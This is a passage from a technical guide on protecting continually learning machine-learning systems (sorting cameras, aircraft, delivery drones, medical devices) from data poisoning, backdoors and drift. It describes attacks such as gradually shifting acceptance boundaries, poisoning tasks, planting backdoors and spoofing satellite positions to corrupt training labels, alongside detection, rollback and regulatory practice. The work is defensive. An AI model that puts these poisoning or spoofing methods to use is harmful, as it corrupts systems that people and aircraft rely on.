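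Before widening the boundary, the team should confirm the labels independently, look for a cause such as a new bottle supplier, and train a trial copy on the additional data. It should also save the old boundary with a version number so that, if the new region turns out to admit bad data, the team can restore the old boundary and identify every example that entered through the new region.

### Boundaries that move by themselves

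Automatically recalculating the boundary from inputs the system has recently accepted would let an attacker move it with a series of points at the edge of the accepted region, as with the anomaly detector described earlier.

A small shift can remove the protection. In the worked example, the radius of 1.5 is safe because the positive average is 2 units from the origin. If accepted examples gradually pull that average to $(1.4, 0)$, a circle of the same radius contains the origin and reversal becomes possible. By the earlier formula for a moving average, an attacker who supplies a little over a quarter of the examples in that class could eventually cause this shift.

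Systems that learn new classes on their own have a more direct version of this problem. The method of Rios and colleagues selects the images least similar to what it has already learned, treats the most clearly unfamiliar ones as a new class, and uses them to find more images of that class. Once it has learned the class, it treats similar images as familiar. Rios and colleagues warn that mistakes at this stage carry over into later tasks and get worse, so they add only the most confident cases at each step. This helps with accidental errors, but a large, consistent set of strange images supplied by an attacker would meet the method's criteria for a new class. A person should therefore approve each new class before the model trains on it.

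Real conditions change, so a boundary that never moves will eventually reject most good data. The team can let software propose a new boundary, but should compare the proposal with the last boundary a person approved, not with last week's automatic version. In the two-class example, the software could reject any proposal that moves a class average more than 0.2 units from its approved position. Even if both averages moved 0.2 units towards the origin, each would still be 1.8 units from it, and a radius of 1.5 would still prevent reversal.

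## Checking each update and undoing bad ones

Suppose the images at the recycling plant turn slightly greener one week. The model should learn from them if the plant has a new bottle supplier, but not if someone has tampered with the lighting to make the model misjudge green glass. If both causes produce exactly the same files, any rule based only on the files will give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

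Checks made before training will let some bad batches through. The team can also check how each batch changed the model before releasing the update, but a real change in conditions changes the model too. An attacker can also poison the data while conditions are changing. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes poisoned examples that contradict a real change, so that the system adapts in the wrong direction or doesn't adapt at all.

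### What no update rule can guarantee

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. They study learners that fit each new task but pay a penalty for moving away from their previous weights:

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big\{ L_t(\theta) + \tfrac12\, (\theta-\theta_{t-1})^{\top} H_t\, (\theta-\theta_{t-1}) \Big\}$$

Here $L_t$ is the average loss on task $t$, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the weights in place. Elastic weight consolidation belongs to this class. An infinitely strong penalty freezes the model, which amounts to rejecting the task. The defender can choose a new $H_t$ for every task, and succeeds if the gap between the model's error and that of the best possible model shrinks to zero as more tasks arrive.

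The attacker knows the current model and data. The result depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large the changes are, and whether they shift the data in a consistent direction or average out to zero.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction | Limited | Consistent shift | No guarantee is possible |
| A constant fraction | Grows at least as fast as the number of tasks | Either | No guarantee is possible |
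| A fixed number, however long the stream | Unlimited | Either | The error shrinks to zero if the learner tests each pair of updates |
| A constant fraction | Limited | Averages out to zero | The error shrinks to zero, and a suitable penalty speeds this up |

A model with one weight is enough to prove the first row. Each update then moves the weight part of the way to the value that fits the new batch, and keeps a share $c_t$ of its old value. If the attacker shifts every batch by $\Delta$ and the model starts with an error of $e_0$, its average error after $T$ batches is

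$$\Delta + c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T\,(e_0 - \Delta)$$

If the product of the $c$'s shrinks to zero, the starting error disappears but the model ends up wrong by $\Delta$. Otherwise, part of the starting error remains forever, even without an attack. For example, the true value could be 20, with a model that starts at 10 and an attacker who adds 3 to every batch. If the model keeps 90% of its old value at each update, it reaches about 22.9 after 50 batches. That would be the right behaviour if the true value had risen to 23.

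The result in the second row has a different cause. Averaging over $T$ batches reduces the variance of random noise by a factor of at most $T$, so if the variance of the attacker's noise grows as fast as $T$, the average does not converge.

Hu and Duan call an attack frequent if it hits any constant fraction of tasks, even one in 100. But the attacker in their proof poisons every task, so the theorem doesn't show that a defence must fail when most batches are clean. A lasting error can also be small. By the earlier formula for the anomaly detector, an attacker who controls 5% of the stream permanently shifts the average by only about 0.05 radii. When an attack is consistent and lasts, tuning the penalty can't solve the problem, and the team needs information from outside the stream.

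### Comparing two updates in a row

Rare attacks are easier to detect because most batches are clean, so a bad one should stand out. The obvious test is the size of the update, but it can flag the wrong batch if an earlier attack has already damaged the model.

Suppose a model has one weight, and each update moves it a fifth of the way to the value that fits the new batch. Clean batches fit 20, but earlier attacks have raised the weight to 30. A clean batch lowers it by 2, to 28. A poisoned batch that fits 30 then raises it by only 0.4. Judged by size, the clean update looks five times as suspicious as the poisoned one.

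Hu and Duan avoid this by combining the two updates so that the influence of everything before them cancels out. For one weight, their score reduces to

$$d_t = \left|\frac{u_t - (1-a)\,u_{t-1}}{a}\right|$$

where $u_t$ is the latest change in the weight, $u_{t-1}$ is the change before it, and $a$ is the fraction of the way that each update moves. In the example, $u_t = 0.4$, $u_{t-1} = -2$ and $a = 0.2$, so the score is 10, exactly the difference between the values that fit the two batches. If the second batch had also been clean, it would have moved the model by −1.6 and the score would have been zero, even though the model was still far from 20.

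The full procedure works as follows.

1. Keep the current model and the versions from before the last two updates.
2. After training on a new batch, calculate the score from the last two changes in the weights. For a large model, this also requires estimates of how sharply the loss rises as each weight changes.
3. Compare the score with recent ones. In the trial on CIFAR-10, the test raised an alarm if the score was more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five.
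4. If there is an alarm, restore the version from before both batches, because the score doesn't show which of them was bad.

The mathematical guarantee uses a calculated threshold in step 3. It limits the final error to an amount proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $T$ is the total number of tasks. If an attacker poisons twice as many tasks, the learner must therefore see four times as many tasks in total to keep the same limit. The proof assumes a linear model with one correct set of weights for all tasks, an attacker who alters only the labels, and data that keeps providing information about every weight.

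In trials on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hu and Duan split 50,000 images at random into 100 tasks and poisoned ten. The test detected all ten poisoned tasks in both trials. On CIFAR-100, where only the last layer of the network was learning, accuracy stayed stable under attack, so monitoring it would not have revealed the poisoning. Accuracy was less stable on CIFAR-10, where the whole network learned from scratch.

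These trials were easy in two ways. The CIFAR-100 attack added 10 to all 768 features describing each image, a crude change that a boundary on the inputs might also have caught. The tasks were random samples of the same images, so conditions never really changed, and the trials couldn't show whether the score separates attacks from drift.

When the data changes permanently, the first new batch disagrees with the one before it, and the learner discards both. The next two batches agree with each other, so the learner accepts them. This does little harm if the plant has a new bottle supplier, but the learner also accepts poisoned batches from an attacker who keeps sending the same poison. An attacker who shifts each batch slightly further than the last can avoid even the first rejection.

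### Frequent small attacks

If nearly every batch contains some poison, rejecting suspicious batches leaves almost nothing to learn from. The model can still learn if the poison is limited and averages out to zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel over time. The attacker can slow learning by adding noise where it moves the weights most. In a simple linear model, the same label error moves the weight of a feature with a typical size of 0.1 a hundred times as far as that of a feature with a typical size of 10.

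Hu and Duan's defence restricts changes to the vulnerable weights more tightly, so that an attacker can't do much more damage in one direction than in the others. Too tight a restriction would stop the model from correcting its own errors, so the method balances the two risks, assuming the worst permitted attack on every task. In a CIFAR-100 test with every task under attack, the model learned faster and lost less accuracy than one with standard elastic weight consolidation. The proof of faster learning covers only the case where the same directions stay vulnerable throughout.

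The replay learner in these experiments kept five images per class from CIFAR-100 and had no penalty on weight changes. Under rare attacks, it did better than elastic weight consolidation because clean stored images kept pulling the weights back while the model trained on a poisoned task. But it did significantly worse than the methods with a penalty when attacks were frequent, which Hu and Duan attribute to the sensitive weights being free to change without one. The store probably also filled up with poisoned examples, since every task was under attack. A team can use replay and a penalty together, though these experiments tested them separately to measure each one's effect.

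### Measuring how the model's responses changed

Pawlak and colleagues propose detecting poisoned tasks from the model's internal responses. They save a copy of the model, train the model on the new task, and run the task's images through both versions. At each layer, they average each version's responses, measure the difference between the averages, and add it to a running total. This total tends to climb more steeply after a poisoned task than after a clean one.

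The threshold is the steepest climb seen in several training runs on an early task that is assumed to be clean, each with a different random starting point. If training on a later task produces a steeper climb, the system restores the saved model and skips the task. This caught 80% of tasks in which every image was blurred, but only 60% of those in which half the classes were blurred, although the half-blurred tasks did more harm to later learning.

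The number of false alarms matters as much as the catch rate. Pawlak and colleagues state that 8% of the tasks in their test set were poisoned, and report an overall accuracy of 92.3% for the fully blurred tasks. Among 1,000 tasks, 80 would be poisoned, and the detector would catch 64 of them and miss 16. An accuracy of 92.3% means 77 mistakes in total, so the other 61 would be false alarms, about half of the 125 alarms raised.

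However, the more detailed results don't fit an 8% share. For half-blurred tasks, the detector passed 97.8% of clean tasks and caught 60% of poisoned ones, which gives the reported overall accuracy of 86.2% only if about 31% of the tasks were poisoned. The results fit a test with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, in which one clean task caused a false alarm. At that false-alarm rate, a stream with 8% poisoned tasks would produce about 20 false alarms for every 64 real ones, so only a quarter of the alarms would be false.

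One false alarm in 45 clean tasks is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Even if the true rate were high enough to make half of all alarms false, there would be about a one-in-six chance of seeing no more than one false alarm in that sample. An operator should therefore plan for between a quarter and a half of alarms to be false, and for more if attacks are rarer. If only 1% of tasks were poisoned, nearly three quarters of alarms would be false even at the observed rate of one in 45.

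The next table shows the effect of looser thresholds. The last two columns are calculated from the 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, and the final column also assumes that 8% of tasks in the stream are fully blurred.

| Threshold, from repeated training on one clean task | Fully blurred tasks caught | Half-blurred tasks caught | Clean tasks flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
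| Highest value | 80% | 60% | 2% | 24% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2% | 23% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% | 71% |

With so many false alarms, permanently skipping every flagged task would waste good data, and the model would never learn a new class that appeared only in a skipped task. This detector may well flag real changes too, since a foggy autumn would blur images much as a faulty lens does. It is better to restore the saved model, quarantine the batch, and look for the cause.

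### Evidence from outside the batch

Engineers normally test an updated model on a validation set held out from the new data. This fails when the whole batch is contaminated, because the validation images are contaminated in the same way. Pawlak and colleagues found that models trained on blurred tasks had reasonable accuracy on validation images from the same task but did much worse on clean test images. The trusted reference set must therefore come from a separate source. At the recycling plant, a technician could photograph bottles from the new supplier with another camera and check their colours against the supplier's records. The model would learn from the main camera's greener images only if doing so also improved its results on the technician's photographs. If someone had tampered with the main camera's lighting, the colours in the two sets of images would differ.

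Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, show how much outside evidence can help. They trained small language models on a stream of factual claims, 30% of which were lies. One filter held back any claim that strongly contradicted what the original model had learned. In one set of tests, it held back 77% of lies about facts the model had learned, but also 75% of true updates to such facts. Its AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

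The researchers then let the model learn a contradictory claim if a trusted source confirmed it. The share of true updates that the model learned rose from 24% to 98% when every true claim had a source, and to 62% when only half did. No lies got in through this route until the researchers let the attacker plant sources. With planted sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, lies rose from 23 to 65 per 1,000 learned claims. A simulated fact-checker without the filter or the sources let through 41 per 1,000. Outside evidence helps only if the person who supplied the data can't also write to the source that confirms it.

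Some methods look for a more specific difference between drift and attack. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), tested this on software that identifies malicious network traffic. They left all Gmail traffic out of the training data so that it would count as real drift, and planted a backdoor in the model. The error rate of an existing detector of poisoned inputs rose from 32% on the original traffic to 72% when the test included Gmail traffic.

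Their own method replaces parts of an input at random and measures how much the model's output changes. Random changes tend to break a backdoor's trigger, so the output changes more for poisoned inputs. In one test, the output changed by about 225% for poisoned inputs, 150% for the new Gmail traffic and 25 to 75% for familiar traffic. The best threshold was between 140 and 160%, close to the average for the Gmail traffic, so the method would presumably still flag many legitimate new inputs. It detects only backdoors, and only after a model has learned them. A team could run it on a trial copy of the model before release.

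Another approach uses a separate AI model to identify what has changed. In *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a fixed image model compares each new batch with recent ones and raises an alarm if the similarity stays low. A second model then looks at some of the images and decides whether they show a new class, different conditions or corruption, or whether the alarm was false. The learner responds accordingly, for example by storing fewer corrupted images for replay.

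On a stream with several kinds of change, the learner's final accuracy rose only slightly, from 82.06% to 82.24%. Yuan and colleagues did not test the system against an attacker, who could make poisoned images look like an ordinary change of season. On one dataset with gradual changes, only the largest of four image models detected every change promptly. The second model's description is useful to a person reviewing alarms, but it shouldn't be the only reason to accept a batch.

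### Releasing a new version

These tests are useful only if someone can stop a bad update before it reaches users. The recycling plant could release its weekly updates as follows.

1. **Separate learning from use.** A fixed version sorts the bottles while a trial copy learns. A system that learns from every input can do this too, if the copy learns continuously and replaces the live version only after passing the tests.
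2. **Save everything that affects training.** Besides the weights, this includes the replay store, the distribution boundary, and any running averages or penalties that the training method uses.
3. **Run fixed tests.** The team chooses the tests and the pass marks before the batch arrives, so that nobody is tempted to adjust them to suit a promising update.
4. **Run the copy alongside the live version.** Both see the same bottles, but only the live version controls the machinery. A person examines a sample of the bottles on which they disagree.
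5. **Release in stages.** The new version controls one of ten sorting lines for a week, and then the others. The old version stays ready to take over.

Data from lines that use the new version should stay in quarantine until the version has passed every stage. Otherwise its mistakes could enter the next update before anyone notices them.

For step 3, the team should run both versions on the same reference images and count the images that only one version gets right. Suppose only the old version is right on nine images, and only the new version is right on one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new version would happen about 1% of the time. This comparison gives a clearer signal than two separate accuracy scores because it ignores the images on which the versions agree.

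Frequent testing also produces false alarms by chance. If the team tests each of 52 updates a year on ten conditions, with a 1% false alarm rate per test, it can expect about five false alarms a year. When an update fails a test, the team should repeat that test on fresh reference images before rejecting the update, rather than lowering the pass mark for all tests.

The team should also compare every update with an older version that a person has approved, because small permitted losses add up, like the small increases in the refund limit described earlier.

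Even a good set of fixed tests can miss a narrow falsehood, because a lie about one fact barely affects a model's answers about others. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested each language model update on up to 200 unrelated facts and undid it if the model had got worse. With a simulated fact-checker that was right 70% of the time, lies made up 14.7% of learned claims with this test and 15.3% without it. Testing also cut the share of new true facts the model learned from 67% to 40%, because undoing an update discarded its true claims along with the lies. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest adding questions closely related to each new claim, but did not try this. For the plant, that would mean testing extra images of whichever colours and suppliers dominate the new batch.

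Staged release can find problems that the reference set doesn't cover, but it needs enough traffic. If a version handles $n$ cases without a certain error, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. To rule out an error rate above one bottle in 1,000 at that confidence, someone has to check the system's results for about 3,000 bottles and find no such error. No amount of ordinary traffic will reveal a backdoor if the attacker waits until full release to use the trigger.

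### Deciding how far to go back

Teams will still discover some contamination months later. They should first stop the model from learning, which usually does little harm, and then work out which saved version is safe. Hu and Duan's procedure keeps only enough history to compare two updates, so a team needs to have kept a longer archive to recover from contamination it discovers late.

Keeping every version can be expensive for a large model that updates often. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it every five hours would take about 25 terabytes a year. The team can reduce this to about 180 versions, or 2.5 terabytes, by keeping every version for two weeks, one a day for the rest of the first three months, and one a week for the rest of the year. Restoring a version from six months ago could then lose up to an extra week of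 good learning. The team should also permanently keep the last version from before the model learned from any unmonitored input.

When the team knows which source was bad, it can use the data log to find the newest version that learned from no suspect data. The suspect period starts at the last independent check that found the source sound, because the fault could have begun any time after that. Suppose the plant discovers a cracked filter on camera 3 on 20 April. Sorting errors became noticeable on 6 April, but the plant last inspected the camera on 2 March. Every image from camera 3 since 2 March is suspect, so the team should go back seven weeks. If it went back only to 6 April, the restored model could have learned from up to five weeks of bad images.

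The team can then retrain the restored version on the other cameras' images from those seven weeks. Before retraining, the team has to replace any labels the contaminated model produced and check other models that learned from its outputs. The restored replay store and boundary must also date from before the suspect period, or the bad images could return in the next update.

Choosing which version to restore is harder when nobody knows where the bad data came from. If the team has a test that reveals the fault, it can test the version in the middle of the archive, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five tests are enough to search 32 versions, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. This finds the first version with visible harm, but the contamination may be older. Poisoned replay, for instance, does its damage only when the next task begins. The team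 should use the result to find the responsible source in the data log, then apply the same rule about the last independent check. If it can't identify the source, it should go back to the last version that learned only from data someone has since verified.

An old version isn't always safer to use. If the plant's customers switched to a new kind of bottle in March, a version from February may sort it badly. The team should test both versions under current conditions. It may decide to keep the contaminated version running, with learning switched off and extra human checks, while it retrains the old one. This makes sense if a cracked filter caused the contamination and the team can measure the effects, but not if the team suspects a backdoor, because the attacker can still trigger it.

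Repairing the contaminated model directly would preserve more of what it has learned, but *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) points out that aggressive attempts to remove a backdoor can damage sound knowledge. A repaired model therefore has to pass the same tests as any other update, and if nobody knows the trigger, those tests can't confirm that the backdoor is gone.

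## Learning limits for drones and other aircraft

Aviation engineers already write down the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For the part of a system that contains a machine learning model, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls these conditions the operational design domain. In EASA's 2024 guidance, the domain consists of parameters such as place, weather and time of day, with a range and an expected distribution for each. The range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. For example, a camera may work in strong wind or in dim light, but not in both at once.

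The operational design domain limits where an aircraft may rely on the model's output, but EASA uses the same domain to select training data and to monitor inputs in operation. One definition can serve both purposes because EASA's guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval, so people choose the training data beforehand. A model that learns from its own flights also needs a distribution boundary to limit which inputs it may learn from.

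The learning boundary is usually narrower than the operational design domain, as with the drone's muddy lens, but it can also include conditions outside that domain. A company that wants approval to fly in fog needs training images of fog, which its current domain excludes. A test crew could collect them on supervised flights, and the company could approve them for training long before it lets customers' drones fly in fog.

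Data can also be unsuitable even when every parameter is in range. EASA calls data a "novelty" if it fits the stated ranges only because the designers left out a parameter that matters. Fresh snow is an example if the domain lists wind, light and height but not ground cover. An "inlier" is a wrong value that falls inside the domain. For example, if software records a sensor reading of 30 degrees Fahrenheit as 30 degrees Celsius, it treats a freezing day as a hot one, but both temperatures may be within the permitted range.

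### A US Navy framework

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues describe a framework for controlling a model that keeps learning after deployment. They work for the US Navy, which wants software to track aircraft on its ships' decks.

The framework uses several image classifiers, each with two sets of weights. The active set changes as new data arrives, and the reserve set stays fixed until the active set replaces it. A replacement requires all of the following:

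- A human supervisor approves it, unless the operator has switched off the need for approval.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old weights fail those standards, or the new weights perform better and the operator has told the system to maximise performance.

A separate network, the manager, combines the classifiers' answers according to how trustworthy each seems. It uses measures such as the gap between a classifier's two most likely answers and the distance from the new image to the nearest training image. Another monitor uses reconstruction error to spot unfamiliar images.

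A further monitor compares the system's performance with its requirements and can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down. It also keeps a test set to detect forgetting. It can't measure accuracy on live images, because nobody has labelled them, so it uses the trust measures instead. If contaminated training makes a model confidently wrong about new images, its trust measures may still look good, and the test set may not include the affected cases. Human approval is therefore important, even though it can be switched off.

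The framework also treats unfamiliar data in almost the opposite way to a distribution boundary. When the manager rates none of the classifiers as reliable, it requests a new or retrained one, and the retraining software groups the uncertain images for training. This helps when a new type of aircraft is on the ship's deck, but it carries the same risk as in other systems that learn new classes on their own, so a person should approve the images before training.

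Goodman and colleagues tested parts of the framework on small pictures of rotated digits, not on aircraft. They trained one classifier on 80 digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees. It scored 100% on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees and 22% on digits rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. A perfect score after training on only 80 digits suggests that the test at 10 to 20 degrees was very easy.

The reconstruction error rose as digits turned further from the angles in the training data, so it measured unfamiliarity reasonably well. But the classifier still worked at 10 to 20 degrees, and an operator who grounded the system at the first sign of unfamiliar data would have lost the use of it at those angles.

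The retraining trials started with classifiers trained on digits at angles of 0 to 20 degrees, then showed them digits at steadily larger angles. In the trials that Goodman and colleagues call "quickly changing", retraining made no significant difference. In their "slowly changing" trials, retraining kept accuracy higher and extended the range of angles the system could handle, provided the software also replaced old training data quickly. Without quick replacement, confidence fell, and the monitor raised an alarm when the digits reached 50 to 60 degrees.

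The labels don't quite match the stated speeds, which were 10 degrees per step in the "quick" trials and 5 to 20 in the "slow" ones, so something other than speed may explain part of the difference. Each result is also an average of only three runs. The trials included no attacker, and Goodman and colleagues deferred tests of the parts that predict and certify future performance.

### Networks that learned in flight

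Years earlier, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project had flown neural networks on a crewed, modified F-15 fighter to study whether they could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. Engineers trained the project's first networks on the ground. A later version, flown in the mid-2000s, kept adjusting its weights in the air to reduce the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended responses.

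NASA's engineers ran the network on a separate computer and put a limiter between its output and the main flight controls, rather than trying to prove that the network would always learn something sensible. The limiter passed only corrections that fell within a window. If the network's output stayed outside the window, the window moved towards it at a fixed maximum speed. If this went on too long, or the output reached an outer limit, the system switched the network off and the aircraft went back to its ordinary controls.

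Suppose the window initially allows corrections of up to 2 units, its limit can move by 1 unit per second, and the system switches the network off after three seconds at the limit. If a faulty network suddenly outputs a correction of 8, the controls receive 2 at first and no more than 5 before the shutoff. The limiter works the same way whether the cause is a broken sensor, an attacker or a programming error. But it limits only the network's effect on the controls, so the network could still learn something wrong.

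Even a limited network can cause problems. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights in which the software imitated a jammed tail surface. Learning generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but pilots also encountered a tendency towards roll oscillations, in which their own corrections kept the aircraft rocking.

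In related research, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2005) checked the data the network learned from. *Novelty Detection for a Neural Network-Based Online Adaptive System* describes their method, which draws a boundary around known flight data and flags anything outside it. This aircraft's system can't simply exclude all flagged data from learning, because the network is there to learn from the unfamiliar data that a jammed tail produces. A broken sensor also produces unfamiliar data, so the system would need separate evidence, such as a reading from a position sensor on the tail, to tell which had failed.

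Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology, restricts learning in another way. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, first train a network on the ground to produce a set of features that describe how air pushes on the drone. In flight, the network stays fixed, and the controller adjusts only the coefficients that combine those features:

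$$\hat f = \phi(x)\,\hat a$$

Here $x$ describes the drone's motion, $\phi(x)$ contains the features, $\hat a$ contains their coefficients, and $\hat f$ is the estimated force of the air. Suppose two features currently have values of 0.5 and 2, with coefficients of 1 and 0.3. The estimated force is 1.1 newtons. If the wind strengthens and the drone's movement implies a force of 1.7 newtons, the controller can match it by raising the second coefficient to 0.6.

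The training used only 12 minutes of flight data. In wind tunnel tests at up to 12.1 metres per second, including winds stronger than any in the training flights, the drone followed its path much more closely than it did with established adaptive controllers.

This design limits how much bad data can affect what the drone learns. A faulty sensor can distort a few coefficients but can't change the features, and the operator can reset the coefficients before every flight. The estimate can still be badly wrong if a coefficient grows very large, so the coefficients need limits too. The method is better suited to adapting to wind than to recognizing objects, because a drone can measure how far it has strayed from its path within a fraction of a second, but it gets no immediate signal when it misidentifies an object on the ground.

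### What the regulators accept

EASA's current proposal, NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, would not allow a certified aircraft system to keep learning while it operates. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it expects systems to learn offline, with new versions introduced through controlled and documented changes. Systems would still be monitored in service so that operators can detect a decline in performance. A second proposal will connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules.

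EASA (2026) has since invited comments, until August, on a new draft that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Developers can freeze a model after reinforcement learning, so covering the technique doesn't in itself permit learning in flight. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

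It isn't obvious how these rules would treat a controller like Neural-Fly. EASA's 2024 guidance defines online learning as continuously updating a model's parameters from data acquired in operation. Read literally, that definition covers the updates to Neural-Fly's coefficients, even though the network itself never changes. A company planning such a system should ask the regulator before building it.

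The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a similar but less absolute position. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A developer can use flight data to train a new version of a learned system, but has to show that each version is safe. A learning system changes continuously, so its developer can't do this for every version and would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that it may require new regulations, active monitoring or repeated certification.

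The FAA also sees small drones as a good way to gain early experience with AI, because society accepts more risk from them than from passenger flights. Drones could therefore eventually be used to test learning systems too, but the roadmap doesn't exempt drones from safety assurance.

The main industry standard won't settle the question soon. Two aviation standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have been developing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but as of late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

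For now, anyone who wants certification should therefore plan to collect data in the air, train on the ground, and release each new version only after testing it. They still need to limit which of the collected data they use for training.

### Limits for a delivery drone

Suppose a delivery drone normally navigates by satellite. As a backup, a neural network estimates its position by comparing pictures from a fixed, downward-facing camera with a map. The company improves this network every month using pictures from ordinary flights, with the satellite positions as labels. The drone also carries a frozen copy of the last version a person approved and uses it to check the satellite position.

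The company sets the following limits. If the measurements fall in different columns, the most restrictive column applies.

| Measurement | Fly and save data for training | Fly, but do not learn | Stop and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Up to 8 m/s | 8–12 m/s | Above 12 m/s |
| Light | Above 2,000 lux | 200–2,000 lux | Below 200 lux |
| Height | 30–80 m | Below 30 m, or 80–120 m | Above 120 m |
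| Gap between the satellite position and the approved camera model's estimate | Up to 3 m | 3–10 m | More than 10 m |

On a bright day with a wind of 6 metres per second, a drone at 60 metres with a gap of 1.5 metres can save its pictures for training. If the wind rises to 10 metres per second, the drone continues the delivery because it can still fly safely, but its new pictures stay out of training. If the gap grows to 14 metres, the drone abandons the delivery, even in good weather.

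Wind and light also need a joint limit. At a height of 60 metres, a gust that tilts the drone at 30 degrees per second sweeps the camera's view across the ground at about 31 metres per second. With an exposure of 1/500 of a second, this blurs the picture by about 6 centimetres on the ground. If the light is a fifth as bright and the exposure five times longer, the blur is about 31 centimetres. The company might therefore allow learning in winds above 4 metres per second only when the light exceeds 10,000 lux.

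The two kinds of limit also work on different timescales. The drone has to decide within seconds whether to turn back, but the company can wait until the next training run to choose which pictures to train on, so it can still reject some that looked fine during the flight. If a flight ends early because the gap exceeded 10 metres, the company should quarantine all the pictures from that flight, including those taken while the gap was small.

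A "stop and return" rule needs a plan for what the drone does without the source it has rejected. If that source is its satellite position, the drone could find its way home using the approved camera model and its motion sensors, or land at a nearby site that the company has already surveyed. Ferreira and colleagues note that backup sensors can deal with sensor faults, but that the response to an entirely new kind of object shouldn't depend on getting a better answer from the model. If the object on the pad is new to the landing model, the drone should go to another site instead of circling for a closer look.

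Like any tight boundary, the limit on the gap can exclude the examples the network most needs, here pictures taken where the approved camera model is wrong by more than 3 metres. The company should therefore have someone review a sample of the pictures with gaps of 3 to 10 metres and approve those where the satellite position proves correct.

### False positions that look right

An attacker can broadcast false satellite signals (spoofing). Suppose a transmitter near one customer's address makes the drone report a position 2.5 metres east of its true one. The wind, light and height are all genuine and within range, and the gap is usually below 3 metres, so the pictures enter training with labels 2.5 metres wrong. In EASA's terms, each false position is much like an inlier.

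The spoofing does little harm on that day, but it contaminates the backup system. If every training picture from the address is spoofed, the new network may learn the full error. The attacker can later jam the satellite signal, forcing the drone to rely on its camera. When the network estimates that the drone is over the centre of the landing pad, the drone is 2.5 metres to the west, so it would miss a pad 4 metres wide.

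How much worse this can get depends on what the company checks satellite positions against. Suppose it checked them only against the drone's motion sensors, over ten-second periods. A false position that drifts by 0.2 metres per second would differ from the sensors' estimate by only 2 metres in each period and pass every check, but after five minutes it would be wrong by 60 metres. The camera model provides a comparison with fixed points on the ground, so a slow drift can't build up this way.

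The comparison also has to use the version that a person approved, not the latest one. If the latest network has learned an error of 2.5 metres, an attacker can spoof a position 5 metres from the true one, and the measured gap will be only 2.5 metres. After eight monthly updates, the error could reach 20 metres. If every comparison uses the approved version, the limit keeps the error to roughly 3 metres.

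The company can detect a steady error of 2.5 metres by checking its direction as well as its size. Suppose honest errors vary between flights with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres and are equally likely to point east or west. Their average over 25 independent flights then has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A constant shift of 2.5 metres is more than eight times that, so it stands out. The company has to calculate this average separately for each address, because averaging in thousands of honest flights elsewhere would hide an attack on one customer.

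A large average gap can also come from a tilted camera, so it doesn't prove that anyone is spoofing the signal. If a hard landing tilts the camera by 2.4 degrees, its position estimate shifts by about 2.5 metres at a height of 60 metres. The company can tell the two causes apart by flying over the same spot in opposite directions. The error from a tilted camera reverses on the map when the drone turns round, and halves at half the height, while a constant false satellite signal gives the same error in both directions. Checking several drones would help too, since they are unlikely to have identical tilts.

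Some false positions would still go undetected. A shift of half a metre is less than twice the standard deviation of the average, so 25 flights wouldn't reliably reveal it. At an address with one delivery a week, even a large shift could take months to confirm, so the company should keep pictures from such places out of training until it has enough flights. Alternatively, a surveyor could measure the exact position of a marker on the pad. The company could then detect the error from the drone's pictures of that marker, without relying on the satellites or the network.

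## Learning limits for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more open than Europe's aviation regulator to systems that learn while in use. It will consider a medical device that updates its own model if the manufacturer describes the changes in advance and shows how it will keep them safe.

As with aircraft systems, a medical device's model can stay fixed between releases or change automatically in use. The FDA also distinguishes global changes, which are identical on every device, from local changes, which adapt a device to one hospital or patient. For example, a company might retrain a model that reads scans once a year and send the new version to every hospital, which is a manual global change. An insulin device that adjusts itself to its owner makes a local change automatically.

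An error in a local change affects only one patient, but at full strength, while an error in a global change reaches everyone, usually diluted by other patients' data. A company can test a single global version on thousands of records before releasing it, but it can't do that for every version if 10,000 devices each adapt to their owners. Instead, as with learning systems in aircraft, it has to show that the method of adapting is safe.

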